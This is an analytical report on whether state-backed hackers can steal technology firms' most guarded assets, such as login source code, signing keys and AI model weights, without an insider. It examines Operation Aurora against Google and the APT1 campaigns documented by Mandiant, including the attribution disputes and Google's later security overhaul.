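# Remote State Intrusions into Technology Firms as Evidence That Hackers Can Steal Crown-Jewel Assets Without an Insider

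## What the cases are asked to show

Governments have used hackers to spy on technology companies since at least the mid-2000s. Many of these operations are remote intrusions, in which the hackers gain and use unauthorized access over networks, without entering the building or getting willing help from anyone who works there. The question is whether a state's hackers can steal what a technology firm guards most closely through remote intrusion alone.

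Six cases bear on whether remote hackers can steal a technology firm's most valuable assets without an insider. Operation Aurora hit Google and more than two dozen other companies in 2009 and 2010. The Chinese group APT1 ran campaigns against many firms from 2006 to 2013. The Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds breach reached Microsoft's source code, among much else. In 2023 a Chinese group used a stolen Microsoft key to read government email, and Russian hackers entered Microsoft's corporate systems soon afterwards. In 2025 the networking company F5 disclosed that intruders had stolen its source code. One sound case would be enough to show that such a theft can happen, though not how often it does. These are also only the cases that became public. Many of the national security experts whom RAND (2024), an American research organization, interviewed for a study of AI security said that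 the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never been made public.

### Crown-jewel assets

A firm's crown-jewel asset is the data or system whose theft would do it the most harm. What that is depends on the business.

For a company with many millions of user accounts, one possible crown-jewel asset is its login source code. Source code is the text of a program as engineers write it, and the login code is the part that checks passwords and decides who gets in. A thief with a copy can take time to search it for mistakes that would let an outsider in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel with members from industry, reports in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group believed to be behind Operation Aurora tried to learn where companies kept their login code and which engineers worked on it.

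A signing key is much smaller, short enough to print on a page or two. When a user logs in, the service issues a token, which the user's browser sends with each later request so that the user doesn't have to retype the password. Each token carries a signature that only the secret signing key can produce, and other machines accept the token if the signature is valid. Anyone who copies the key can therefore forge tokens for any account it covers, without a password. The Cyber Safety Review Board calls signing keys "the cryptographic equivalent of crown jewels" for a cloud provider.

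An AI developer's most obvious crown-jewel asset is its model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that encode what it can do. Training takes vast computing power, data and know-how; RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, a model from 2023. A thief who has the weights skips nearly all of that and needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. Once a state has a copy, the developer cannot take it back or control what the state does with it. The danger is current. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three of five on a scale devised by RAND. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, describes level three as enough to stop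 criminals but not a government's skilled hackers.

In all these cases, theft means copying. The firm still has its code, key or weights afterward, so it may learn of the theft only from traces in the logs or from what the thief does next.

An intruder can do more harm by altering some crown jewels than by stealing them. A build system turns source code into the finished product, so an intruder who controls it can slip hostile code into an update that thousands of customers install. This is one form of supply-chain attack, in which hackers reach a victim by compromising a supplier whose software or service the victim trusts.

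### Willing insiders and deceived employees

The official American definition of an insider is broad. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from CISA, the US civilian cyber defense agency, applies the word to anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them. Harm such a person does "wittingly or unwittingly" counts as an insider threat. The guide classes an employee who clicks a link in a fraudulent email as an accidental insider threat. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reported that the agency's revised guide of September 2026 still covers negligence and unintentional acts.

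CISA's broad definition suits a firm planning its defenses, since the damage may be the same whether or not the person knowingly helped. But it does not help decide whether a state needs an accomplice, because it would make nearly every intrusion that begins with a fraudulent email partly an inside job. For remote theft, the distinction should depend on what the person knew. A willing insider is someone with authorized access who knowingly helps the attacker. A deceived employee, whose account or device the attacker takes over without their knowledge, does not count as an insider.

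Attackers usually deceive an employee by phishing, which means sending a message that tricks the recipient into running hostile code or giving up a password. In spear-phishing, the attacker first researches one person or a small group and writes the message to fit. Phishing an engineer counts as a remote attack because the attacker has recruited nobody. A team on another continent can write to a hundred engineers and lose very little if ninety-nine delete the message. To recruit an agent, the attacker has to find someone who is in debt or angry with the company, approach them, and risk being reported to the security department.

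RAND makes much the same distinction. Its list of 38 ways to steal model weights groups social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access, with password cracking under compromised credentials. It puts bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job under human intelligence. The two categories also need different defenses. Requiring a physical security key at login can defeat a good deal of phishing, but it does nothing about an engineer who has taken a bribe.

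An employee who copies files under blackmail counts as a willing insider because the employee knows whom the copying helps, though "willing" is an awkward word for someone under coercion. A contractor who sells a password also counts, but an engineer who ignores a security update out of laziness does not. An investigator has to rule out what CISA calls a collusive threat, in which an insider works with an outside attacker.

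Under the narrower definition, an intrusion can count as "without an insider" even if it relied on an employee's mistake. A firm whose staff were never tricked might therefore fare better than the firms in these cases did.

### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a widely used catalog of what intruders do. It divides an attack into 14 kinds of activity, from reconnaissance to the final damage. Five stages are enough to follow the cases, and an invented example shows how they connect.

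Suppose a company stores documents online for paying customers, and a foreign intelligence service wants the company's signing key. The service's hackers find a conference talk by Ana, an engineer who works on the company's login system. They send her a message about the talk with a link to a web page. The page uses a zero-day, a flaw in her browser that its maker does not yet know about, to install a small program on her laptop. This first foothold is called initial access.

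The intruders could instead have started with a password from an old leak or a flaw in an internet-facing server. Software flaws were the entry point for 31% of breaches in the latest annual count, ahead of stolen credentials for the first time, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). That count covers breaches across industries, so it is only a loose guide to what states do.

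Next, the program on Ana's laptop copies her saved passwords and the token that shows she has already logged in. The hackers load that token into their own browser, and the company's systems treat them as Ana. With the token, many systems will not ask for a password or a code from her phone.

With Ana's account, the hackers can open whatever she can, which does not include the signing key. So they begin lateral movement, which means moving from the first account or machine they compromised to others in the same organization. They find an administrator's password that a colleague left in a script in a shared folder. The password works on a server Ana has never used, where they collect more passwords.

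A large company has to document where things are for its own engineers, so hackers can often find the asset through a routine search of that documentation for words like "signing" and "login". Once they find the key, they copy it out of the network, a step called exfiltration. A key is easy to hide in ordinary traffic, but the weights of a leading AI model can run to terabytes, which gives defenders a better chance of noticing the theft.

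Ana hasn't agreed to any of this and may never know about it. The company has had a chance to catch the hackers at every stage. Dwell time is the interval between an intruder's first access and its detection, and the longer it lasts, the more mistakes the intruder has time to recover from.

### Corporate, development and production systems

Ana's laptop and the signing key would normally be in different parts of the company. The corporate network is used for email, documents and other office work. Engineers write, store and build source code in the development environment. The production environment runs the live services that customers use, and a careful firm lets few people and machines connect to it. The barriers between these parts may be separate accounts, blocked network routes, or separate computers for sensitive work.

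Login source code is therefore usually kept in the development environment, and a signing key in production. Model weights are needed in both. Researchers use them to build a model, which then has to serve customers over the internet around the clock. RAND notes that this limits how far a commercial developer can isolate the weights.

No firm can completely separate these environments, because new code has to move from development into production, and the engineers who move it also read email. The hackers behind Aurora seem to have understood this, since the Cyber Safety Review Board reports that they tried to learn, among other things, how companies move their login systems into production. Sensitive data can also end up outside production. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of it as a separate attack route, and an intruder who finds one on the corporate network does not need to enter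 production.

### How investigators name a state

Attribution is a judgment, based on evidence, about who carried out an intrusion. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* notes that it can mean tracing an attack to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, or to the party ultimately responsible. A claim that a state was behind an intrusion requires identifying the party responsible. Tracing a connection to a server in Shanghai, for example, reveals little about who pays the operator. Lin adds that some uncertainty always remains.

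Investigators first examine the hackers' techniques, the malware, and the servers that controlled it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide for members of the US Congress. They then consider who would have wanted this victim's data, compare their findings with those of other governments and companies, and test rival explanations. They usually assign a level of confidence to their conclusion. High confidence means that they have no reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives remain possible. Low confidence means that the evidence points to one actor but has significant gaps.

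The Congressional Research Service also ranks accusations by who makes them. A court's finding of guilt ranks highest, followed by an indictment and then an official's public statement. Security companies rank lower because, although they publish evidence, they usually cannot see classified intelligence. They tend to name a group they have been tracking, sometimes called an advanced persistent threat (APT), rather than a government. News reports based on unnamed officials rank below security companies. Accusations by victims, which rarely come with evidence, rank lowest, alongside claims on social media.

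That ranking fits these cases badly. Google and Microsoft were victims, but both also employ teams that track state hackers, and Google's team linked the 2023 Microsoft intruders to Operation Aurora. Their attributions deserve more weight than an ordinary victim's, but also some suspicion, since a company that has lost something valuable would rather blame a powerful foreign state than its own carelessness. Governments do not always show their evidence either. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a comparison of several states' practice, found that only some official accusations mention any evidence and that few give a level of confidence.

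The wording repays attention. In the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the three American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by querying them in bulk, "Likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is a good deal less than direction, and "likely" weakens it further. (The copying there went through the models' outputs, so it is a different matter from stealing weights over a network.)

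Even a very confident attribution does not establish whether an insider helped. Microsoft attributed the 2023 intrusion to a known Chinese group, but nine months after discovering the intrusion, it still could not say how the group had obtained the key.

### Five questions for each case

1. What did the intruders take? They may have looked at a file, copied it or changed it, and a company's statement that they "accessed" source code leaves all of these open. It also matters whether the thing was a crown jewel or merely embarrassing to lose.
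2. Did they work remotely from first to last? To answer that, someone has to know how they got in. Logs that would have shown it may be gone, since companies commonly keep some kinds for only 30 days, and hackers who plainly worked over the network in May may have had other help in March.
3. What does anyone know about help from inside? An investigation that looked for a willing insider and found no sign of one is worth more than a report that never mentions the possibility. Neither amounts to proof that there was none.
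4. What did the separation between systems do? It may have stopped the intruders or only slowed them. It may also have made no difference, because the asset, or a copy of it, was already on the less protected side.
5. Who noticed, and when? A firm that hears of an intrusion from a customer or a government agency has had its own alarms fail, and the dwell time shows how long the intruders had to search.

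## Operation Aurora against Google, 2009–2010

Operation Aurora was a series of intrusions into Google and other large companies. Google made the intrusions public in January 2010. The name comes from a file path in the hackers' software, according to *Malicious Life Podcast*, a history series from the security company Cybereason. The Washington Post article *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data* (Nakashima, 2013) describes Google as the first American firm to volunteer that hackers in China had broken into its systems. But Google disclosed little about what it had lost, and most of the public detail about the hackers' route and target comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

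### From a chat message to the source code

Markoff (2010), in *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System*, gives the fullest account of how the hackers got in. This New York Times article relies mainly on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the investigation. That person said the theft began when a Google employee in China clicked on a link in an instant message and opened a web page that gave the hackers access to the employee's computer. CRN's *RSA*, a trade-press report on research by the security company McAfee, describes the same lure at other victims, a link sent by email or instant message from what looked like a trusted source.

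The web page exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. A researcher had reported the flaw to Microsoft months earlier, and the company planned to fix it in a later update. It still counts as a zero-day because users had no fix to install when the attack came. According to Cybereason, the hackers began working on the flaw in April 2009, four months before the researcher reported it.

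The hackers used the flaw to install a backdoor that became known as Hydraq. A backdoor is a hidden program that lets an outsider operate a computer over the internet. They then went from the computer in China to the machines of an important group of developers at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

The hackers seemed to know the names of Gaia's developers. Gaia was the program that checked users' passwords and signed them in to almost all of Google's web services, and Google had described it in public only once, at a technical conference four years earlier. The hackers had access to Moma, an internal directory with details of each employee's work, and Markoff suggests they may have looked the developers up there. This is a simpler explanation than an informant, though Google reportedly investigated whether anyone in its China office had helped the hackers.

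The intruders first tried to get into the developers' work computers and then used more sophisticated techniques to reach the repository where the Gaia code was stored. They copied the code to computers owned by Rackspace, a web-hosting company in Texas, and public accounts don't trace it any further. According to Markoff's source, the raid took less than two days.

Former officials, however, told Nakashima that the hackers had been searching through Google's servers for at least a year. Both accounts could be right if the raid on Gaia came at the end of a much longer stay. In that case, the hackers were inside by December 2008, before the date Cybereason gives for the start of work on the Internet Explorer flaw. They would have needed another way in, which neither article describes, and the message to the employee in China would not have been the initial access.

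Google says it detected the attack in mid-December 2009. Android Authority's *Here are the craziest stories from the new Hacking Google documentary* (2022), a summary of the company's film about the response, describes how Heather Adkins and other security engineers noticed a message to an employee on December 14 that at first looked like ordinary phishing. The hackers then changed their methods faster than the security team could respond. Investigators pulled hard drives from computers across the campus, and Google got the hackers out by cutting every employee off the network and resetting every password.

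### Why the source code system gave intruders so much

Google used Perforce, a commercial program that stores source code and tracks changes so that many engineers can work on it at once. According to a paper by Google employee Rick Wright, cited in the trade magazine CIO, 8,000 engineers had access to a single Perforce server with about 600 gigabytes of data.

After the attacks, McAfee examined Perforce and found several weaknesses. The program sent passwords over the network unencrypted and let anonymous users create accounts. It also ran with more privileges than it needed, so an intruder who broke into it had a better chance of taking over the machine it ran on. *Operation Aurora*, a summary by the open-source software foundation CNCF, concludes that the hackers most likely used weaknesses of this kind.

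That conclusion is probably wrong. Alex Stamos, a partner at the security firm iSEC Partners, told CIO that the hackers did not need to break into the source code systems because they controlled engineers' computers that already had access to them. Perforce (2010), which unlike Stamos had a product to defend, made the same point in its reply to McAfee. It added that McAfee had tested a trial version, which came with its security features turned off, and had not shown that the weaknesses played any part in the attacks.

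If Stamos is right, fixing every weakness on McAfee's list would have done little to protect Google. The hackers had the same access to Perforce as the engineers whose computers they were using, and those engineers could see far more code than their jobs required. Stamos thought this broad access was the bigger problem because it let the hackers reach so much code from a few machines.

McAfee's chief technology officer, George Kurtz, said that companies guarded their financial systems closely but left their code open to almost anyone on the internal network. They also kept few logs of who had opened it, which would have made it hard to tell afterward what had been taken. His colleague Dmitri Alperovitch, who later became deputy chair of the Cyber Safety Review Board, told Wired that the systems that held the code were "wide open". He called them the crown jewels of most of the companies,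 worth much more than the financial and personal data the companies worked so hard to protect.

Besides code, such a system may hold a record of flaws the company has found but not yet fixed, which Kurtz considered the biggest prize. An intruder with the right permissions can also change the code. The experts Markoff interviewed worried that the hackers might have meant to put a backdoor into Gaia that Google would then install in its own data centers. They thought this would have been remarkably difficult, especially once Google knew of the theft. None of the accounts reports that the hackers altered Google's code.

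Companies have been slow to close off their Perforce servers. SecurityWeek's *Unsecured Perforce Servers Expose Sensitive Data From Major Orgs* reports that the researcher Morgan Robertson found 6,122 of them on the open internet in spring 2025. On 72% of these, anyone could read the source code without logging in. About a year later, 2,826 were still at the same addresses, and 54% of those remained open. Robertson says that many servers on internal networks have the same insecure settings, so an intruder who gets into a corporate network may still be able to reach the code directly.

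### What the hackers took

Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), the company's public statement of January 12, says that the attack on its corporate infrastructure "resulted in the theft of intellectual property", but does not specify what was stolen. Google believed that a primary goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that the hackers had largely failed. They appeared to have got into only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details such as the creation date, but not the text of any message.

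Google also found that outsiders had been routinely reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of other advocates of human rights in China. It treated this as a separate matter because the outsiders had not got in through Google's systems and had most likely tricked those users or infected their computers.

The claim that the stolen property included Gaia came three months later, from Markoff's single source. Google declined to comment. *Google Password System Hit in Cyber-attack, Report Says* (Prince, 2010) and Forrester's *More detail surfaces about the attack on Google* soon repeated the story, but both took it from the Times, so they add no independent support. Forrester, a research firm, explains that a hacker might prefer the code to the passwords because a few thousand stolen passwords open only a few thousand accounts, while a weakness in the login system could expose every account. According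 to Markoff, the hackers do not appear to have taken any Gmail passwords.

The Cyber Safety Review Board provided better support in 2024. It says the group behind Aurora wanted to know about the login code and its engineers, and where and how companies managed the cryptographic keys for login cookies, the tokens that keep a user signed in. The board adds that the group is known for stealing source code and forging tokens to get into targeted people's email. Google has linked the group to the theft of Microsoft's signing key and to a 2011 theft from the security company RSA.

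The board's account closely matches Markoff's, including the interest in particular engineers. However, the board describes what the group looked for at organizations in general and does not say that the group stole Gaia. Its account also relies on a briefing from Google, a competitor of Microsoft, which the board was criticizing. Google has since quoted the board's praise of its security overhaul in a white paper promoting its own office software.

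It is beyond reasonable doubt that remote hackers stole valuable intellectual property from Google. The company admitted the theft when it could have stayed silent, as most of the other victims did, and repeated the admission in *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*, a 2022 post about its security teams. The hackers very likely stole the Gaia code too, but this is less certain. Markoff's source was close to the investigation, and the board later described a group with exactly this interest, but Google has publicly confirmed only the theft of "intellectual property". There is no comparable evidence that the hackers got the keys. Their limited access to Gmail suggests that they did not, since anyone able to forge login cookies could have read the activists' messages in full.

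In 2013 Nakashima reported a second loss. Current and former US officials said the hackers had also got into a database with years of information about court orders to monitor Google's users. It covered thousands of orders from judges around the country. The most sensitive were classified orders from the court that approves surveillance of foreign spies and other foreign targets. China could have used those orders to learn which of its agents in the United States the FBI had discovered, and then to pull them out or feed the Americans false information.

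The officials said Google told the FBI about this breach soon after finding it but never announced it. Google and the FBI then argued for months over whether the FBI could see the company's technical logs, and Google turned away an agent who had traveled to its headquarters to investigate. An FBI assessment found no damage to national security.

Several officials are better sourcing than Markoff's one source, but they were unsure how much the hackers had learned, so the report is stronger evidence that the hackers accessed the database than that they stole information from it. The article also makes at least one mistake. It says that Google admitted in its January 2010 statement to losing its search engine's source code, which the statement never mentions.

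David Aucsmith, a Microsoft official, seemed to corroborate the story when he told a conference that hackers had also looked for Microsoft accounts under wiretap orders. Microsoft then denied that the campaign had compromised its servers, and Aucsmith said he had not meant to cite any specific Microsoft analysis. In any case, the database was probably not a crown jewel for Google in the way Gaia was, since the government would have suffered the worst of the harm.

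### The other companies

Google said in January that the hackers had similarly targeted at least twenty other large companies in the internet, finance, technology, media and chemical industries. In March it referred to more than twenty other American companies. Later counts are higher. CNCF gives a total of more than 34 organizations, including Yahoo, Symantec, Northrop Grumman, Morgan Stanley, Dow Chemical and Rackspace, whose computers received the stolen Gaia code.

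Few of the other targeted companies said anything in public. Dark Reading's *Spear-Phishing Attacks Out Of China Targeted Source Code, Intellectual Property* reported that Adobe had confirmed an attack, which it learned of on January 2. Adobe had not yet found evidence that the hackers had compromised sensitive information, but its investigation was far from finished. The hacking podcast Darknet Diaries links to a news report from the same month that Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, was investigating cyberattacks. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes Google as the only company that both confirmed it was a victim and publicly blamed China. The evidence from Aurora is therefore mostly about Google. McAfee reported that hackers had downloaded source code from some of the other companies, but without those companies' own accounts, there is no way to tell how much the code mattered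 to them.

Google first said that the attack came from China but did not directly accuse the Chinese government. Two days later Helft and Markoff (2010), in *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity*, wrote that it was still unclear who was responsible. Investigators traced the attacks to computers at two campuses in China but acknowledged that the hackers might have been hiding their real location. By 2022 Google was calling Aurora a nation-state attack. The best public evidence for that is the long record of the group Google links to Aurora. The group's later targets included the email of American officials who dealt with China. The Chinese government denies hacking foreign computer systems.

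### How Google rebuilt its login systems and internal network

The Cyber Safety Review Board describes several changes that Google made after Aurora, including one that would make a stolen signing key much less useful. Google moved as far as it could to stateful tokens, each with a unique identifier that Google records in a database when it issues the token. A thief with the key can still forge a token with a valid signature, but Google can reject it because the database has no record of it. The board notes that this method cannot cover outside services that rely on a cloud provider's login system.

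Google shortened the lifetime of tokens that still depend on a signature alone and began replacing signing keys automatically wherever possible. An intruder who spends months locating the keys may therefore find that the most valuable one has already expired.

Google also required its staff to log in with a physical security key as well as a password. Security keys stop much phishing, but they would not have stopped the attack Markoff described, which installed malware on the employee's computer without needing the employee's password.

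The largest change was to the internal network. Before Aurora, Google, like most companies, gave people in the office or on a virtual private network (VPN) direct access to internal services and locked everyone else out. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) explains that once an attacker gets past the outer barrier, the rest of the internal network is relatively easy to reach. The Aurora hackers had done this when they went from one computer in China to the developers in California.

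Google called its replacement BeyondCorp. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) sets out its three rules. The network someone connects from does not determine what they can open. Google decides on access from what it knows about the person and the device. It checks and encrypts every request, including those after login. A hacker who took over an office computer would no longer gain much merely from being on Google's network.

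Aurora was only one of the reasons for BeyondCorp. Saltonstall (2017), in *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*, dates the project's start to 2010, just after the attack. But Tishbi and colleagues give as much space to employees who worked from home or on their phones and found the VPN a nuisance, and they say most of the basics took several years to put in place.

BeyondCorp did not fully solve the problem that Stamos had pointed out. If hackers control the computer of an engineer who is allowed to read the login code, and Google has not noticed anything wrong with the machine, their requests look like the engineer's own. Google is still working on this. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026), co-written by Heather Adkins, who helped discover the Aurora intrusion, describes a system that judges each action on each file or other resource instead of granting access to a whole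 application, as older systems did. The system takes into account what the person should be working on, and it applies to AI agents as well as people. Google already uses early versions of it. An engineer who opens a few files of login code would get them as usual, but a sudden attempt to copy the whole program could set off an investigation or a demand for further proof of identity.

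## The APT1 campaigns, 2006–2013

*APT1*, a report that the American security company Mandiant published in February 2013, covers 141 organizations that one group of hackers broke into over seven years. Companies hire Mandiant to find out how intruders got in and to remove them, and much of the report comes from that work. Mandiant called the group APT1 and concluded that it was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Most of the public evidence about Aurora, which Mandiant attributes to a different group, concerns one company.

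Critics mostly disputed Mandiant's conclusion that the Chinese army was behind APT1. They objected much less to the company's account of how the hackers worked, which is more useful for judging what remote hackers can steal.

### How the hackers worked

The hackers usually began with spear-phishing. They opened free webmail accounts in the names of a target's colleagues or bosses and wrote about topics the target might expect. In April 2012 they sent Mandiant's own staff a message that seemed to come from the chief executive, Kevin Mandia, with a link to details of a press release, but nobody clicked it. At another organization, a recipient replied that they weren't sure the message was genuine and hadn't opened the file, and within 20 minutes one of the hackers wrote back, "It's legit."

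The file was usually a ZIP archive with a program inside. Some of the hackers disguised the program as a PDF by giving it an Adobe icon and putting 119 spaces between ".pdf" and its real extension, ".exe".

Opening the program installed a backdoor. The backdoor initiated contact with the hackers because firewalls are better at blocking incoming connections than outgoing ones. The simplest kind of backdoor fetched a web page from a server the hackers controlled and read commands hidden in the page's code. The hackers could then use it to install a more capable backdoor that recorded keystrokes and copied files.

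Next they collected passwords. Computers normally store a password as a hash, a number calculated from the password that is very hard to reverse. The hackers copied the hashes with tools anyone could download. They could then guess passwords until one produced a matching hash, or sometimes log in with the hash itself.

Once they had a valid account, the hackers could move around much as an employee would. They used ordinary Windows commands to list the network's computers and administrators, and a Microsoft tool to run programs on other machines. Mandiant notes that this is hard to detect because real administrators do the same things. If a company let staff connect remotely with only a password, the hackers logged in that way too. They also installed more backdoors on other machines so they could stay in the network if someone found the first.

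Finally, they compressed the files they wanted into password-protected archives, often split the archives into smaller pieces, and sent them out through a backdoor or a standard file-transfer program. They had two tools of their own for stealing email. In one case, a hacker came back once a week for four weeks, each time taking only the past week's messages.

Nothing in this routine depended on a zero-day. The group wrote its own backdoors and kept improving some of them for years; Mandiant documented 42 families. But it stole passwords and moved between machines much as other hackers did. Mandiant describes no willing insider at any victim, although it does not say whether its investigators looked for one.

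### The scale of the thefts

The 141 victims were organizations in 20 industries, and 115 of them were in the United States. In January 2011 alone, the hackers broke into at least 17 new organizations in 10 industries. They were probably still stealing from many earlier victims, since they kept access to a victim's network for an average of 356 days. The largest theft Mandiant saw was 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organization over ten months, or about 21 gigabytes a day.

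The total amount of data stolen is much less certain. Mandiant states as fact in its summary that the group stole hundreds of terabytes, but later says only that this is likely. The hackers deleted their archives after copying them, victims' monitoring systems rarely recorded the theft, and Mandiant often arrived after the remaining traces were gone.

Information technology companies were the largest group of victims. Defense Daily's *Aerospace among industries targeted by Chinese cyber attacks, Mandiant says* reported that aerospace came second. Mandiant gives no exact count for either industry, but the scale on its bar chart ends at 20, so information technology companies made up no more than about 14% of the 141 victims. Technology firms were a minority even with the electronics, satellite and telecommunications companies, which Mandiant counted separately. The other victims included mining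 companies, law firms and food producers.

Many of these organizations were probably easy targets. Richard Bejtlich, Mandiant's chief security officer, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2012 that victims of such groups lacked the tools, processes, staff and mindset to detect and respond to them. A technology firm with a good security team would have been harder to steal from, but the report does not show how much harder. The 141 organizations include only those that APT1 breached, so the figures cannot show how often the hackers failed.

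The sample is also limited to intrusions that Mandiant was in a position to see, and the company acknowledges that the number of victims may have risen each year partly because its business was growing. Mandiant believes it saw only a small fraction of the group's activity.

Mandiant also sells protection against such hackers, so it had a commercial reason to make them look formidable. However, Virus Bulletin, in *Hundreds of APTs linked to Chinese Army department* (2013), judged its report on APT1 far too detailed to dismiss as publicity. In the company's announcement, *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, Mcwhorter (2013) acknowledged that by publishing the report, Mandiant risked losing much of its ability to watch the group.

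The Internet Governance Project's *China the US and cybersecurity* (2013) objected to Mandiant's description of the hackers' network as "vast". Mandiant had confirmed 937 servers and inferred that the group needed dozens or even hundreds of operators. The Internet Governance Project thought that 20 to 30 people could have run the whole operation. If so, the case is more worrying for defenders, because a team that small could steal from many organizations at once.

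### What the hackers took

Mandiant lists the kinds of files the hackers stole, including blueprints, descriptions of manufacturing processes, test results, pricing documents and executives' email. It rarely says which victim lost what, or how closely the victim had guarded it. In one of the few examples, the hackers broke into a wholesale company in 2008 and spent the next two and a half years reading the email of its chief executive, top lawyer and others. During that time, news organizations reported that China had negotiated a price cut of at least 10% on one of the company's main commodities. Mandiant concedes this may be a coincidence.

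eWeek's *Chinese Military Group Identified in Attacks on U.S. Networks* lists RSA among the group's targets. In 2011 hackers stole data from RSA about SecurID, its system of one-time passwords. That would be strong evidence of APT1 stealing a crown-jewel asset from a technology company, but Mandiant's report does not name RSA, and Google has linked the theft to the group behind Aurora.

The best evidence about particular files comes from American prosecutors. In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398 on 31 counts. These were the first criminal charges the United States had brought against known state hackers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*. The indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014), names six victims.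 The charges are allegations, and the officers are presumed innocent unless convicted.

The most valuable designs came from Westinghouse, which was building four AP1000 nuclear power plants for a Chinese state-owned company. Prosecutors allege that in May 2010 Sun Kailiang, one of the officers, copied the specifications for the plants' pipes, pipe supports and pipe routes. A competitor could have used these to build a similar plant without paying to design the piping. Sun later took email from the chief executive and other senior managers about how to negotiate with the Chinese company. The hackers took at least 1.4 gigabytes of data from Westinghouse between 2010 and 2012.

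The pipe designs were trade secrets, but they covered only one part of a plant whose safety features Westinghouse had spent 15 years developing. Westinghouse had already agreed to give the Chinese company some of its technology, with limits on its use. The stolen designs were valuable, but it is hard to say whether they were what Westinghouse most needed to protect.

SolarWorld, a German solar-panel maker with factories and offices in the United States, may have lost something closer to its crown jewels. In at least thirteen intrusions in 2012, the hackers took details of its production lines, its input costs and its lawyers' confidential advice on a trade case against Chinese manufacturers. They also took cash-flow spreadsheets, from which a competitor could work out how long SolarWorld, already struggling against cheaper Chinese panels, would survive a financial shock.

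At the other four victims, the hackers took email or information that would help with later intrusions. They copied the usernames and passwords of more than 7,000 employees of Allegheny Technologies, a metals company, and a list of about 1,750 computers at U.S. Steel. They stole 2,907 emails from Alcoa, an aluminum company, including some about a deal with a Chinese state-owned company. They also read the email of senior staff at the United Steelworkers union, which campaigned against Chinese trade practices.

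None of the six victims was primarily a software or online services business, and prosecutors do not describe how well any of them had protected the stolen files. Prosecutors explain how phishing emails let the hackers into U.S. Steel, but not how Sun first got into Westinghouse. The APT1 campaigns are therefore strong evidence that remote hackers can steal valuable commercial secrets in bulk with fairly ordinary methods, but much weaker evidence that the same methods would work against a well-defended technology firm's best-guarded asset.

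### Whether APT1 was Unit 61398

In 2010 Mandiant wrote that there was no way to determine how far the Chinese government was involved in such intrusions, but by 2013 it thought it had the evidence to do so.

The first part of Mandiant's case places the hackers in Shanghai. They rarely connected to a victim directly, but worked through other computers they had broken into, known as hop points, so that an attack might seem to come from an American university or a small business. Mandiant watched some of these hop points and over two years recorded 1,905 logins with Remote Desktop, a Microsoft program for controlling a distant computer. The logins came from 832 internet addresses, of which 817 were Chinese, and nearly all of those belonged to four large blocks in Shanghai. In 97% of the logins, the keyboard was set to simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China.

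The second part, which connects the hackers to one army unit, relies more on inference. Unit 61398 is headquartered in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, and two of the four address blocks appear to serve that district. Mandiant found that the unit recruited people with computer skills and good English. It also found a memo in which managers at state-owned China Telecom agreed to give the unit fiber-optic connections for national defense.

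Some of the hackers were also careless. One, who signed his malware "UglyGorilla", had asked on a Chinese military website in 2004 whether China had cyber troops. Another often used the password "2j3c1k", which Mandiant interpreted as short for second bureau, third division, first section. Unit 61398 is the cover name for the second bureau of an army intelligence department. Mandiant concluded that either APT1 was the unit or another large, secret organization was doing the same work immediately outside its compound.

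China's defense ministry denied the accusation, and a spokesman said the armed forces had never supported hacking, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2013). Radio Free Asia's *China Hits Out at Cyber Attack Claims* reported the ministry's argument that the report lacked technical proof because it relied on internet addresses, which hackers can hijack. Bejtlich had told eWeek that Mandiant used addresses but relied mainly on other evidence.

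Western critics had better objections. The security expert Jeffrey Carr, in *Mandiant APT1 Report Has Critical Analytic Flaws*, accepted that China spied on companies but complained that Mandiant had not ruled out other explanations. After a call with three of its executives, Carr (2013), in *More on Mandiant's APT1 Report*, gave the company some credit for considering alternatives, but still not rigorously enough. He also pointed out that Mandiant had called Hebei, a province hundreds of miles away, a borough of Shanghai, and had placed a company "across the river" from the unit when it was 33 kilometers away. According to Carr, the twelve-story building that Mandiant thought held about 2,000 staff was the unit's preschool.

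If Carr is right about the building, Mandiant's estimate of the unit's size loses much of its support, but a preschool for the children of the unit's staff still suggests that the unit was nearby. His more serious point is that Intel, NEC and many other technology companies also operated within eight miles of the unit and would have used the same fiber-optic cable. An address in Pudong is therefore weak evidence that the army was responsible.

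Mandiant also argued that the hackers' targets matched China's economic plans, because they included four of the seven industries that the government's latest five-year plan marked as strategic. In *Mandiant's APT1 "Mission" problem*, Carr (2013) thought such plans were far too general to show what a particular group was after. The Internet Governance Project asked why hackers working from the plan would have skipped the other three industries. This part of Mandiant's case is weak, because a group that steals from 20 industries will hit some strategic ones by chance.

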